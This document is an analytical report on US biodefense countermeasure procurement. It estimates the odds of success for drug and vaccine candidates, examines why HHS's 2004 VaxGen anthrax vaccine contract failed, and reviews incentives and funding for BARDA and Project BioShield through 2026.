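The five candidates did about as well as one would expect. Matheny cites average pass rates of 56 percent for phase 2 and 65 percent for phase 3, so a drug in phase 2 has about a 36 percent chance of passing both. With four candidates in phase 2 and one in phase 3, the expected number of successes was 2.1. Two succeeded, the smallpox vaccines ACAM2000 and Imvamune (now sold as Jynneos). The program had very few candidates, too few to prove much, but there is no sign that they failed unusually often.

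### How many candidates are enough?

Suppose that each candidate for a threat has the same chance of success, *p*. It fails with chance 1 − *p*. If the candidates succeed or fail independently, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The averages in Matheny's dissertation give a realistic value for *p*. About 83 percent of drugs pass phase 1, and multiplying that by the 56 and 65 percent for the later phases gives 30 percent. At that rate, five candidates entering human trials have an 83 percent chance of producing at least one success. The two Marburg vaccine candidates that BARDA is backing would have about a 51 percent chance if both were entering human trials.

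Each extra candidate helps less than the one before. The fifth adds seven percentage points to the chance of success, and the tenth adds one. Starting earlier in development also requires many more candidates. Kadlec's 2010 case studies put the chance of success for a candidate that has not yet reached human trials at about 8 percent, and at that rate it takes 28 candidates to reach a 90 percent chance of at least one success.

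Matheny, Mair and Smith (2008), in *Cost/success projections for US biodefense countermeasure development*, applied historical success rates to the government's list of requirements. They argued that the budget largely determines the chance of meeting those requirements, so the government must decide how much risk of failure it will accept and budget accordingly. HHS had listed the products it wanted but had not specified how sure it needed to be of getting them.

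Matheny's dissertation updated the exercise in 2013 with Mair, Smith and a fourth author. They found 32 candidates for eight requirements covering infectious agents, leaving out any that HHS had already contracted to buy. Carrying all 32 through human trials until they failed or won approval would cost $4.2 billion over ten years. The president's budget request for BARDA that year, $415 million, nearly covered the first year's $428 million. But the existing candidates would leave several requirements unmet, and better odds meant adding more:

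| Minimum chance of success for every requirement | Extra candidates | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Existing candidates only (0% to 90%, depending on the requirement) | 0 | $4.2 billion |
| 70% | 19 | $5.8 billion |
| 80% | 35 | $7.2 billion |
| 90% | 64 | $9.8 billion |

Raising the chance of success from 70 to 80 percent costs $1.4 billion, and raising it from 80 to 90 percent costs $2.6 billion. The second step is more expensive because it halves the chance of failure, from 20 percent to 10, while the first cuts it by a third. The figures exclude laboratory research, large-scale manufacturing and the stockpile. Matheny doubted that Congress would pay for the larger portfolios and suggested accepting smaller trials, concentrating on the one or two worst threats, or offering companies other rewards.

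### The projections against the record

Thirteen years later, we can compare the 2013 estimates with what the FDA has approved. Two of the requirements were for antibiotics against the two broad classes of bacteria, Gram-negative (such as plague) and Gram-positive (such as anthrax).

| Requirement | Estimated chance in 2013 | Approved by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax vaccine | 90% | Cyfendus |
| Anthrax antitoxin | 83% | Anthim |
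| Filovirus treatment | 77% | Inmazeb and Ebanga, for Ebola Zaire only |
| Smallpox antiviral | 67% | Tembexa |
| Filovirus vaccine | 64% | Ervebo, for Ebola Zaire only |
| Gram-negative antibiotic | 61% | Emblaveo, for drug-resistant infections |
| Junin antiviral | 26% | None |
| Gram-positive antibiotic | 0% | Nuzyra, for pneumonia and skin infections; the stockpile plans to hold it for anthrax |

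Adding up the chances gives an expected 4.7 successes out of eight. By a strict count, there have been three: the anthrax vaccine, the anthrax antitoxin and the smallpox antiviral. A generous count, which includes filovirus products that cover one virus and antibiotics approved for ordinary infections, gives seven. The projection falls between the two, so the record does not contradict it, but this is weak support because either count would be consistent with the projection. The difference between the counts, which greatly changes how successful the program looks, comes entirely from how strictly one reads the requirements.

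The formula gave a Gram-positive antibiotic a 0 percent chance of success because Matheny's survey found no candidates, but Nuzyra then came from ordinary commercial development. A model built only on known candidates will miss products that come from elsewhere. Such products are more likely for an antibiotic, which has paying patients, than for a Junin drug.

Outside events also affected the result. The 2014 epidemic in West Africa contributed a good deal to the Ebola products by bringing new money and making human trials possible. BARDA's budget grew too. Congress gave it $1.05 billion for fiscal 2026, about two and a half times the 2013 request, although that money must also cover chemical and radiation threats.

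### When candidates fail together

The formula's assumption that one candidate's failure has no bearing on the others is often wrong in biodefense. Candidates for the same threat usually depend on the same animal tests, because nobody can ethically expose people to anthrax to see whether a vaccine works. Kadlec examined seven countermeasure programs in 2010 and found that the lack of validated animal models was a risk in all of them. The candidates also have the same main customer, so a single budget cut can end several at once. If five vaccines all train the immune system to recognize one protein, an attacker who alters that protein may defeat all five.

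Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that some shared cause sinks every candidate. The chance of at least one success is then 80 percent of what the formula gives. With *p* at 30 percent:

| Candidates | Independent failures | With a 20% chance of shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 24% |
| 2 | 51% | 41% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% |
| 10 | 97% | 78% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 80% |

The loss is somewhat smaller if the historical 30 percent already reflects some shared failures. Either way, adding similar candidates cannot raise the chance of success above 80 percent, so a government that wants a 90 percent chance has to address the shared cause of failure, for instance by paying for the animal model.

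It can also spread its funding across different approaches. If three of the same five candidates use one approach and two use another, and each approach has an independent 20 percent chance of failing altogether, the chance of at least one success rises from 67 to 72 percent. The highest chance that adding candidates could achieve rises from 80 to 96 percent.

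## Why did the first large contract fail?

In November 2004, HHS signed the first contract under Project BioShield, agreeing to pay VaxGen, a small California company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. Two years later HHS canceled the contract without having received a dose. GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007) reports that an HHS official had put the contract's chance of success at 80 to 90 percent, while a VaxGen official had put it at 10 to 15 percent.

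### The order

The United States already had a licensed anthrax vaccine, BioThrax, which the military gave to its troops. It required six doses over 18 months, then a yearly booster. In 2002 the Institute of Medicine called it safe and effective but "far from optimal." Military researchers had found in the 1980s that they could protect animals with fewer doses by using one purified anthrax protein, called recombinant protective antigen (rPA). Genetically engineered cells can make this protein, so the manufacturer doesn't need to grow anthrax.

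Because vaccine candidates often fail, NIAID paid two companies, VaxGen and the British firm Avecia, to develop rPA vaccines. VaxGen's first contract, in September 2002, covered a pilot batch, a small safety trial and a plan for making 25 million doses. The second, a year later, was worth $80.3 million and was to run until October 2006. It covered phase 2 trials, several million doses made to commercial standards, and tests of the vaccine's stability (whether it stays safe and potent in storage). NIAID reimbursed VaxGen's costs under both contracts.

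HHS asked for bids in March 2004 without waiting for the results. Four manufacturers responded, and HHS chose only VaxGen. The price was $11.70 a dose, or $35.10 for each person's three-dose course. VaxGen had to deliver 25 million doses within two years and the rest within three, and HHS would pay nothing until delivery.

The order would have covered 25 million people. Officials thought that was enough to respond to simultaneous attacks on New York, Los Angeles and Washington, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarized in CIDRAP News' *Newspaper says lobbying helped sink anthrax vaccine* (2007). HHS said the figure came from modeling and expert advice, but GAO found no objective data to support it.

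VaxGen was founded in 1995 to finish developing an HIV vaccine, and it never had more than 120 employees during its anthrax contracts. Three months before it won the large contract, Nasdaq stopped trading its shares because its financial reports were late (VaxGen, 2007). The shares rose 17 percent to $16.79 on news of the contract, BioWorld reported.

### Two years of delays

In spring 2005, VaxGen found that an aluminum additive meant to strengthen the vaccine was weakening it. The company had to change the formula, and by May 2006 it could no longer meet the November deadline. HHS moved the first delivery to 2008 but also required more tests, without paying for them. VaxGen's shares fell 37 percent in one day, to $4.99, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Wants More Tests of VaxGen's Anthrax Vaccine*.

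The day before VaxGen announced the delay, GAO had warned Congress that the contract left no margin for error. The first 25 million doses were due in six months, and VaxGen had not yet completed either of its NIAID contracts.

On November 3, 2006, the FDA stopped VaxGen from starting its second phase 2 trial because the company's data did not show that the vaccine would stay potent during the study. HHS gave VaxGen until December 18 to start the trial. CIDRAP News' *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006) reports that the company gave the FDA more stability data on December 13 and that the agency found them insufficient. HHS ended the contract on December 19.

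### How ready was the vaccine?

GAO's first explanation for the failure was that HHS bought the vaccine too early. Scaling up from a pilot batch to tens of millions of doses of consistent quality is among the hardest parts of making a vaccine, and VaxGen had barely begun it. Industry experts told GAO that it was nearly impossible for any company to start just after phase 1 and deliver on the contract's schedule. NIAID officials also thought it was too soon to buy.

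HHS officials cited the urgency they felt after the anthrax letters. GAO replied that the three years between the letters and the award were long enough to examine the risks. The award may also have slowed the work it depended on, because NIAID then canceled some later tasks in its own contract with VaxGen to pay for earlier ones that the company was struggling to finish. HHS denied that the purchase had displaced NIAID's support, but GAO maintained that NIAID's funding had largely stopped.

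Officials told GAO that they had no formal way to judge how mature the vaccine was. Their confidence was subjective and differed greatly from the other estimates.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of success | Doses to expect, on average, from an order of 75 million |
|---|---|---|
| HHS official | 80–90% | About 64 million |
| Industry experts, for a vaccine at the stage HHS later said this one had reached | 30%, after 5 to 8 more years | About 22 million |
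| VaxGen official | 10–15% | About 9 million |

GAO did its interviews in the summer of 2007, so hindsight may have influenced the figures from HHS and VaxGen, and by then VaxGen had reason to make the terms look impossible. But the experts' figure is close to the historical average success rate of about 36 percent for a candidate entering phase 2, which assumes no deadline. If each candidate had a 30 percent chance of success, HHS would have needed about five independent candidates to justify the confidence its official had in one.

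NASA and the Defense Department already used technology readiness levels to decide whether a new component was mature enough to build into a larger system. The levels rate how far a technology has come from an idea to a working product, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. HHS asked for comments on a version for medical products in September 2006, three months before it canceled the contract. The version it later adopted is roughly as follows.

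| Level | Work at this level | VaxGen's vaccine in November 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Review the science and form a hypothesis | Done |
| 3–5 | Find a candidate, test it in animals, start designing the manufacturing process | Done |
| 6 | Make a pilot batch and run phase 1 trials | Phase 1 done, stability tests unfinished |
| 7 | Scale up production and run phase 2 trials | Phase 2 at least a year from completion |
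| 8 | Show that batches are consistent, run the decisive studies, win approval | Not reached |
| 9 | Monitor the approved product | Not reached |

On this scale the vaccine was at level 6 or 7, but HHS officials told GAO that it had been at level 8. They may have used an earlier draft with different steps, since the experts thought a vaccine at that level still needed five to eight years of work. The officials also rated it at level 8 in December 2006, which implies that two years of work had not moved it forward.

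Rating a product's readiness level requires officials to list the unfinished work. In 2004 that list would have included the stability tests, the phase 2 trials and large-scale production, which would have been hard to complete in two years. A readiness level doesn't give the probability that a product will succeed, and officials who want to buy the product can rate it too generously.

HHS rejected this part of the audit. It said it had evaluated all four bidders rigorously, that companies it consulted in 2003 had called the timeline achievable, and that its inspector general had found the award consistent with the BioShield law. GAO answered that it had questioned whether it made sense to demand 25 million doses in two years, not whether the award was legal. The companies' assurances are weak evidence, because a firm that hopes to win a contract has little reason to call the buyer's schedule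 impossible.

### Terms the company did not expect to meet

VaxGen's leaders told GAO that they knew the odds were poor when they signed. They were counting on HHS to relax the schedule. The company's spokesman told BioWorld (2006) that HHS had added the timeline shortly before the award and that VaxGen had "objected strenuously" but was too small to argue.

HHS gave a different account, saying that VaxGen had supplied detailed plans that projected success. Both accounts could be true, since a company can complain about a deadline and still submit a plan that meets it. John Clerici, a lawyer who advised vaccine makers, told BioWorld that VaxGen was entirely to blame because it had not delivered what it promised.

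The contract was a poor bet for VaxGen if it expected HHS to enforce the terms. A 12.5 percent chance of earning $877.5 million is worth about $110 million, before subtracting the cost of making 75 million doses. By December 2006 the company had spent more than $175 million on the vaccine, some of it reimbursed by NIAID. Signing the contract makes more sense if VaxGen expected to get more time.

VaxGen also lacked the people to solve its technical problems. GAO's experts said that a large manufacturer could assign a whole department to a stability problem, while a firm of VaxGen's size could spare only a few scientists. VaxGen's chief scientific officer left during the phase 2 work. NIAID convened a panel of outside experts and says it offered to pay for specialists to help, but VaxGen turned them down. VaxGen says that NIAID refused to fund the work the panel recommended.

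### How much evidence was enough?

When HHS and VaxGen signed the contract, neither knew how much evidence the FDA would require before anyone could use the vaccine. HHS planned to stockpile it before it was licensed. Under the contract, people would receive it in an attack through a "contingency use" protocol for experimental products. FDA officials told GAO that they did not use that term. The rules for experimental products require written consent from each recipient and the kind of records kept in a clinical trial, which is hardly practical for millions of people in an emergency.

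The emergency use authorization, which Congress created four months before the award, eased those requirements. But the FDA did not describe the evidence it would want for one until June 2005, seven months after VaxGen signed. NIAID had assumed that a BioShield product needed to be about 30 percent of the way to a license, but it thought the new guidance called for 85 to 90 percent.

The FDA had good reason to ask for more. A dying patient may reasonably accept a poorly tested drug, but officials might offer this vaccine to millions of healthy people. If it seriously harmed one person in 100,000, giving it to 25 million people would harm 250. A trial with a few hundred volunteers would probably miss the problem.

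The FDA also disagreed with VaxGen and the other agencies about what the next trial was for. At a meeting in December 2005, it learned that VaxGen, HHS's preparedness office and the CDC expected the second phase 2 trial to provide the evidence for emergency use. The FDA had seen the trial as preparation for phase 3. In January 2006, ten months before the first doses were due, it told VaxGen what it would require.

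HHS had meanwhile ordered 10 million doses of BioThrax as a stopgap, and the FDA told VaxGen that doctors would use the new vaccine only after BioThrax ran out. VaxGen said this raised the standard its product had to meet. HHS replied that the required evidence had not changed, but agreed that the new vaccine had become less likely to be used. HHS seems right about the evidence, but the BioThrax order weakened the case for being patient with VaxGen.

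HHS argued that no one can know the exact requirements at the start of a project that may take eight years, and that VaxGen was responsible for asking the FDA about them, which it did not do until December 2005. GAO answered, convincingly, that if the requirements were bound to change, HHS should not have fixed the price and set a two-year deadline. The seller in a fixed-price contract pays any unexpected costs, so such contracts suit work whose costs both sides can estimate.

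### Did lobbying end the contract?

The Los Angeles Times investigation also attributed the failure to politics. Emergent BioSolutions, which makes BioThrax, saw the new vaccine as a threat to its survival. Between 2004 and mid-2007 it paid 52 lobbyists $5.29 million, and they told members of Congress and the administration that VaxGen had not shown it could deliver. Under BioShield, HHS could advance up to 10 percent of a contract's value, which was about $88 million in this case. VaxGen asked for an advance, and the official who oversaw BioShield purchases told the newspaper she had sought permission to pay one. Officials "at the highest level" refused.

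Philip Russell, a vaccine scientist who had supported the VaxGen program as a senior HHS official, thought the company would probably have solved its problems with a little more time. HHS said it canceled the contract because VaxGen performed poorly.

Lobbying may help explain why HHS refused the advance and would not extend the last deadline, but it does not explain why the additive weakened the vaccine or why the FDA found the stability data inadequate.

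### What HHS changed, and what became of the vaccine

GAO recommended that HHS state, before any future purchase, how it would use the product and what evidence it would require. HHS agreed and began requiring bidders to show they had already discussed the requirements with the FDA. But GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented because HHS had not done enough. GAO's two other recommendations concerned BioThrax. HHS set up a shared inventory with the Defense Department in March 2008 so that troops could use doses before they expired, but it did not destroy doses that had already expired.

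GAO also criticized HHS for not formally studying what went wrong. Craig Vanderwagen, the HHS official in charge of preparedness, later conceded to ProPublica that the government "did not fully understand what it would take" to develop the vaccine. He said BARDA had since hired scientists with industry experience.

The two sides settled in April 2007. NIAID paid VaxGen $11 million, mostly for completed work and layoff costs, and HHS agreed to reclassify the cancellation as made for the government's convenience instead of for VaxGen's default. The settlement also released VaxGen from any claim for the extra cost of buying a replacement. In May 2008, VaxGen sold the vaccine to Emergent, the rival that had lobbied against it, for $2 million. Fierce Biotech's *Struggling VaxGen sells anthrax vaccine to rival* puts possible later payments at $8 million plus a share of any sales, and reports that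 Emergent believed the technical problems were solved.

HHS still wanted a new vaccine. It invited interest from manufacturers in May 2007 and planned a formal request for bids that July, but had not issued one by September, according to Government Executive's *Lawmakers concerned over slow pace of anthrax vaccine acquisition* (2007). It asked for bids in 2008, then withdrew the request in December 2009 without buying anything. The FDA has licensed neither VaxGen's vaccine nor Avecia's. In 2023 it licensed Cyfendus, 19 years after HHS signed the VaxGen contract. Cyfendus is Emergent's BioThrax with an added ingredient that strengthens the immune response, and it needs only two doses to protect someone already exposed to anthrax.

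### Who pays for a delay?

Paying only on delivery protected taxpayers' money. According to the Congressional Research Service, HHS paid VaxGen about $1.5 million under the BioShield contract, for security upgrades, and the remaining roughly $877 million became available for other purchases. Clerici thought the case showed why BioShield should not pay for unfinished products. But the government still had no new vaccine, and it had spent two years relying on a single company to provide one.

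This payment rule makes a delay hard for a small company to survive. In the first three months of 2006, VaxGen spent about $14.5 million more on research and administration than it earned, or $58 million a year at that rate. Raising $58 million by selling new shares would have taken about 3.5 million shares at the price after the award, 11.6 million at the price after the May 2006 delay and 39 million at the price after the cancellation. A delay increases the amount of money a company needs and lowers the price at which it can sell shares. A large drug company could cover the same cost from sales of its other products.

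More money alone might not have saved this vaccine. VaxGen raised $130.3 million in June and December 2006 by selling its stake in a South Korean manufacturer, enough to cover two years of losses at the earlier rate. If HHS had paid a 10 percent advance in 2005, most of it would have gone to a company that did not yet know how to keep its vaccine stable, and HHS might never have recovered the money.

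HHS could instead have made smaller payments for specific results, such as a formula that stayed potent for a year, and ordered the 75 million doses only after VaxGen achieved them. That would have cost more than $1.5 million if the vaccine failed, but VaxGen would have had money to work on the stability problem, and HHS would have had a reason to look for a second supplier sooner. President Bush did not sign the law allowing such payments until December 19, 2006, the day HHS canceled the contract.

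## Did a guaranteed buyer bring companies in, and did the guarantee last?

Project BioShield assumed that companies would develop products against rare threats if the government promised in advance to buy them. Small companies took up the offer, but most large ones did not. Congress began taking money out of the fund for these purchases in the fund's first year.

### What a promise is worth

A company that develops a countermeasure spends money now in the hope of a payment years later. Ignoring production costs, the project is worthwhile if

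*pV* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ > *C*

Here *V* is the payment the government has promised, *p* is the chance the product succeeds, *t* is the number of years until payment and *C* is the cost of development. The cost of capital, *r*, is the yearly return investors could expect from similar investments. At 15 percent a year, a dollar roughly doubles in five years, so a dollar due in five years is worth about 50 cents today.

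HHS promised VaxGen $877.5 million for its anthrax vaccine. Assuming a 30 percent chance of success, a 15 percent cost of capital and a five-year wait, that promise was worth about $131 million on the day of signing, which is the most a company should have been willing to spend to earn it. At a 15 percent chance of success, the highest estimate a VaxGen official gave auditors, it was worth about $65 million. VaxGen eventually spent more than either amount, though NIAID reimbursed part of its costs.

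By the same formula, if the chance of success is 30 percent and the wait is five years, a government must promise about $6.70 for every dollar the company spends on development. If it offered three times the development cost, the company would lose money on average.

A large company may still turn down a project that passes this test. Suppose an anthrax drug would leave a company $30 million better off on average, but the same scientists could add $200 million by working on a cancer drug. A company with both options will choose the cancer drug, so the contract will go to a small firm that has only the anthrax drug.

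### Who came and who stayed away

HHS used the ten-year reserve to sign contracts for 12 countermeasures, according to the Congressional Research Service. Five companies received at least $2.5 billion of the $3.3 billion HHS committed: Emergent BioSolutions ($700 million), Bavarian Nordic of Denmark ($652 million), Human Genome Sciences ($530 million), SIGA Technologies ($433 million) and Cangene of Canada ($224 million). None was a large drug company when it signed, although GlaxoSmithKline later bought Human Genome Sciences. All five delivered products, so VaxGen's failure does not show that small companies cannot do this work.

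Guyton, McClellan and Li (2010), in *Synthesis of Business Models and Economic and Market Incentives for Vaccines*, asked why the large companies had stayed out. They were consultants on a review that the health secretary had ordered, and they interviewed people in companies, universities and government. One industry expert told them that "opportunity cost is everything." A representative of a leading drug company said that the word "biodefense" appeared nowhere in its corporate strategy.

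The fund was also small by industry standards. Guyton and colleagues put the cost of a new drug at $1.2 billion or more, while BioShield had $5.6 billion for at least 13 threats, or about $430 million each. The real gap was narrower because such estimates usually include the cost of failed drugs. Biodefense companies could also get development money from NIAID and BARDA, and they did not have to run large effectiveness trials in people.

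One expert called drug development "a game of breadth, not depth," and most interviewees thought the program needed experienced companies, at least for late development, where VaxGen had run short of specialists.

Matheny and colleagues had already concluded in *Incentives for biodefense countermeasure development* (2007) that federal policy was drawing too little private investment. They divided the obstacles into technical, regulatory and market risk, each of which affects a term in the formula above. Technical risk, the chance that a product does not work, lowers *p*. Regulatory risk lowers *p* and raises *t*, because regulators may ask for more evidence than the company expected. Market risk lowers *V*, because the government may buy less than the company hoped, or nothing.

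They recommended that Congress expand BioShield so that HHS could support a portfolio of products with revenues comparable to those of commercial drugs. They also wanted Congress to create tradable vouchers for faster FDA review, which it did nine years later. They asked for a formal evaluation of the incentives and of a "Virtual Pharma", in which HHS would manage projects itself and hire different firms for research, development and production.

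A Virtual Pharma might have helped with VaxGen's vaccine, because HHS could have given the scale-up work to a company that had done it before. But HHS officials would have had to make the decisions that a drug company's managers make, and in 2004 they had no formal way to judge how mature a vaccine was.

Larger companies came in later, mostly with products they could also sell to ordinary patients. In 2013, BARDA put $403 million into GlaxoSmithKline, AstraZeneca, Roche and the Medicines Company to develop seven antibiotic candidates, according to *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research*. In April 2026, BARDA signed a contract worth up to $482 million with Japan's Shionogi for cefiderocol, an antibiotic hospitals already use against resistant infections. CIDRAP's *BARDA places first order for cefiderocol for resistant infections, biothreats* reports that Shionogi will study it against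 plague and melioidosis. Regeneron is an exception, since its Ebola treatment has few buyers besides governments.

BARDA now looks for such cases, and ASPR says that BioShield gives priority, where feasible, to finding new uses for drugs already on the market. This makes sense for antibiotics, because hospital sales keep the factory running between government orders, but it doesn't help with a smallpox drug or a botulism antitoxin. As late as 2018, *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* described how hard it was to interest companies when the government was the only buyer.

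### Paying before delivery

In 2006, Congress allowed milestone payments of up to half of a contract's value, which can greatly change a company's decision. Suppose VaxGen's contract had offered a payment after two years for a vaccine that stayed potent in storage, and the company had a 60 percent chance of reaching that milestone and a 50 percent chance of finishing from there. Its overall chance of success would still be 30 percent, but it would have a 60 percent chance of receiving the milestone payment.

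| Terms of an $877.5 million contract | Worth to the company at signing | Government's average payment | Lost if the vaccine passes the milestone, then fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on delivery | $131 million | $263 million | $0 |
| 20% at the milestone | $184 million | $316 million | $176 million |
| 50% at the milestone | $264 million | $395 million | $439 million |

HHS could make the contract equally attractive by raising the price and still paying only on delivery. To match the second row, it would have to promise about $1.24 billion, and its average payment would be $371 million instead of $316 million. Paying early costs less because the government pays much less to borrow money than a small biotech company pays to raise it.

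The disadvantage, in the last column, is that HHS has a 30 percent chance in this example of paying for the milestone and getting no vaccine. Officials would have to defend that loss to Congress, and it is more visible than the harm of lacking a vaccine that no company tried to make. It is hard to tell how much milestone payments helped, because the same 2006 law also created BARDA and its development money.

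### Lawsuits and paperwork

Companies also feared lawsuits. If VaxGen's vaccine had seriously harmed 250 of 25 million recipients, and each had won $2 million, the company would have owed $500 million, more than half the value of its contract.

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 largely removed this risk. It lets the health secretary protect makers and distributors of a countermeasure from nearly all lawsuits, except in cases of willful misconduct. Injured people can apply to a federal compensation program instead, so taxpayers pay some of the cost that companies would have paid, and the injured may bear some of it too. Guyton and colleagues listed liability protection among the incentives already in use in 2010, when large companies were still staying away. The protection adds nothing to what a company earns, so perhaps it mainly removes a reason to stay out.

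The BioShield law also gave HHS shortcuts around ordinary purchasing rules. Officials could use simplified procedures for larger purchases, limit competition in more circumstances and hire experts under personal services contracts. GAO reviewed these powers in July 2009 and recommended only that HHS add a full risk assessment to its written controls on their use. BARDA did so that September and NIH a year later. That is fairly reassuring about misuse, but the recommendation was not about whether the shortcuts attracted companies.

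BARDA's 2013 deals with antibiotic makers used a type of agreement called an "other transaction", which is exempt from many federal contracting rules. This may have made BARDA easier to work with. But the companies also received $403 million for drugs they could sell elsewhere, so the lighter paperwork probably didn't decide whether they took part.

### A reward outside the budget

Congress found a way to reward companies without buying their products. When the FDA approves certain drugs, it gives the developer a priority review voucher. The holder can sell the voucher or use it on any other drug, which the FDA then aims to review in six months instead of ten. For a drug likely to sell $1 billion a year, that would mean roughly four extra months of sales.

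Congress created vouchers for tropical diseases in 2007, for rare pediatric diseases in 2012 and for countermeasures against material threats in 2016. GAO's *Drug Development* (2020) counted 31 vouchers of the three kinds through fiscal 2019, most of them for pediatric diseases. Companies had sold 17 of the 31, for between about $67 million and $350 million each. In 2022 and 2023, the price was around $100 million, according to Pharmaceutical Technology.

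The evidence that vouchers lead to new drugs is weak. GAO found only four studies that analyzed data on the question, and those studies found little or no effect. All seven companies GAO interviewed said vouchers had influenced their decisions, but six called them one factor among several and one called them pivotal. Those companies had an interest in keeping the program.

The formula may explain why the effect was small. A voucher worth $100 million on approval, with a 30 percent chance of success and a five-year wait, adds about $15 million to a project's value at the start. Even at the record price of $350 million, it adds only $52 million. That could change a close decision, but it would rarely pay for a trial program. Voucher prices also tend to fall as the FDA issues more of them, so the reward shrinks if the program succeeds in attracting companies.

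Vouchers can also go to companies that did not need the incentive. Pfizer earned one for Paxlovid, its COVID-19 pill, according to FDA's *Issuance of Priority Review Voucher; Material Threat Medical Countermeasure Product; PAXLOVID* (2024). Pfizer had sold billions of dollars' worth of the drug, largely to governments, before the FDA approved it in May 2023. A voucher also creates no stockpile, because the developer receives it on approval whether or not the government buys the product.

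The FDA's power to award countermeasure vouchers ended after October 1, 2023, but companies can still use vouchers they already have, according to FDA's *21st Century Cures Act MCM Related Cures Provisions*. Congress brought back the pediatric vouchers in its February 2026 spending law, according to BioCentury's *Spending law a rebuke to proposed White House biomedical cuts* (2026).

### Did the government pay too much?

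The companies say the government pays too little and too unpredictably. The Alliance for Biosecurity, a coalition of countermeasure makers, argues, much as ASPR does, that cutting funds wastes the research already paid for. For fiscal 2027 it asked Congress for $1.4 billion for BARDA and $1.0 billion for BioShield. Its members would receive much of that money, but the point about waste is fair, especially for products in late trials.

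The opposing argument is that the government overpays under purchase contracts. HHS agreed to pay SIGA about $255 for each course of its smallpox antiviral and Human Genome Sciences about $4,240 for each dose of its anthrax antibody. To a critic, these prices could look like an enormous markup over the cost of making the drugs.

That comparison is unfair to the companies if they risked their own money, because the price of a success has to cover the failures and the wait. With the numbers used earlier, a company paid $6.70 per dollar of development cost only breaks even. But the argument is much stronger when the government also paid for development. Suppose a drug cost $100 million to develop and federal grants covered $80 million. The company needed a promise of about $134 million to break even, instead of $670 million. If HHS sets the price as though the company had carried the whole risk,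 taxpayers pay twice for the share the grants covered.

Repeat orders raise the same problem. By the time the stockpile needs replacements, the risk that the drug will fail has passed, so the price should fall toward the cost of manufacture plus a reasonable profit. A lone seller has little reason to lower it that far. The federal totals don't include what each company spent of its own money, and neither side can prove its case without that figure.

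HHS could find out more by asking companies to report their own development spending and agree on prices for later orders when they sign, while it can still choose another supplier.

### What became of the ten-year fund

The Congressional Research Service traced what happened to the $5.593 billion reserve.

| Use | Fiscal years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts to buy countermeasures | 2004–2013 | About $3.3 billion |
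| Transfers to BARDA for late development | 2009–2013 | $1,825 million |
| Transfer to NIAID for basic research | 2010 | $304 million |
| Transfer for pandemic influenza | 2009 | $137 million |
| Canceled | 2004–2005 | $25 million |

About 41 percent of the fund never went to purchases, but four-fifths of the diverted money went to BARDA, which spent it on developing the same kinds of products. VaxGen's failure had suggested that companies needed help before delivery more than a larger reward afterward, so moving money from purchases to development was defensible. Companies with signed contracts did not lose their funding, because Congress drew on money that HHS had not yet committed.

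The transfers hurt companies that had not yet signed contracts. A firm that began work in 2005, expecting to compete for a share of $5.6 billion, found much less money left by the time its product was ready. Guyton and colleagues warned in 2010 that the transfers sent companies a "negative signal" about the government's commitment. They also noted that Congress had announced no plan for the fund after 2013, which mattered to any company whose product would not be ready by then.

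Congress replaced the fund with annual budgets. The 2013 preparedness law authorized up to $2.8 billion over five years, or $560 million a year, but an authorization only sets a ceiling and Congress has to provide the money separately. For fiscal 2014 it provided $255 million, less than half. The amounts have since grown, according to ASPR and, for 2022, the Alliance for Biosecurity:

| Fiscal year | BioShield | BARDA development |
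|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $780 million | $745 million |
| 2023 | $820 million | $950 million |
| 2024 | $825 million | $1,015 million |
| 2025 | $825 million | $1,015 million |
| 2026 | $850 million | $1,050 million |
| 2027 (president's request) | $725 million | $760 million |

HHS committed an average of $330 million a year to purchases under the ten-year fund. BioShield has had more money than that in recent years, even after adjusting for inflation, but without a guarantee. A company might prefer the smaller, guaranteed fund, because it cannot plan an eight-year project around a budget that Congress sets one year at a time.

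The contracts changed too. HHS committed the full $877.5 million to VaxGen at signing, subject to delivery. In Shionogi's contract, the first order is for $37 million, and BARDA has options to buy more later. Options let the government avoid buying something it no longer wants, but a company cannot count on them, so they are worth much less than their face value in the formula.

### The cost of a promise that might not hold

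In September 2023, Congress let several time-limited parts of the preparedness law expire. BARDA and BioShield continued because their legal authority is indefinite, according to ASPR, and because Congress kept funding them. A Senate bill that never became law would have extended BioShield through fiscal 2033, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *PAHPARA Section by Section*. Lawmakers were still trying in November 2026, when the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan announced a new House bill cosponsored by Neal Dunn, a Republican.

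The more serious shock came in August 2025, when HHS said it would wind down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth about $500 million. These vaccines, which include two of the main COVID-19 vaccines, carry genetic instructions for the body's cells to make a harmless piece of a virus. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that mRNA vaccines do not protect well against respiratory infections, but many vaccine scientists rejected that claim.

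Most of this was push funding, so HHS was not breaking promises to buy finished vaccines. But companies had planned on the government staying interested in the technology. The government can generally end a federal contract for its own convenience if it pays for work already done. The company then recovers its costs but not the profit it had hoped for, and it may have turned down other projects in the meantime.

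The formula can include this kind of risk. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that a new administration or Congress abandons a program, the program has a 59 percent chance of surviving five years (0.9 to the fifth power). A promise like VaxGen's would then be worth about $77 million at signing instead of $131 million. To make up the difference, HHS would have to promise about $1.49 billion instead of $877.5 million, and taxpayers would pay that higher price whenever the program survived. Setting funds aside in advance can therefore save money, provided companies believe Congress will leave those funds alone.

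### Budgets and prizes in 2026

The president's fiscal 2027 request would cut BioShield by 15 percent and BARDA's development budget by 28 percent. ASPR's summary gives a lower figure for BARDA, $654 million, because the request moves about $106 million of staff costs to another account. The request also adds $325 million for a reserve of the active ingredients in essential medicines, which is more than three-quarters of the two cuts combined.

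Three months after that request, PHEMCE published its $66.9 billion estimate of five years' needs. For 2027, the estimate includes $13.7 billion for BARDA and BioShield, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. The president had asked for about $1.4 billion on the same basis. Congress is unlikely to provide the larger sum, but a company estimating its future market has official figures that differ by a factor of about ten.

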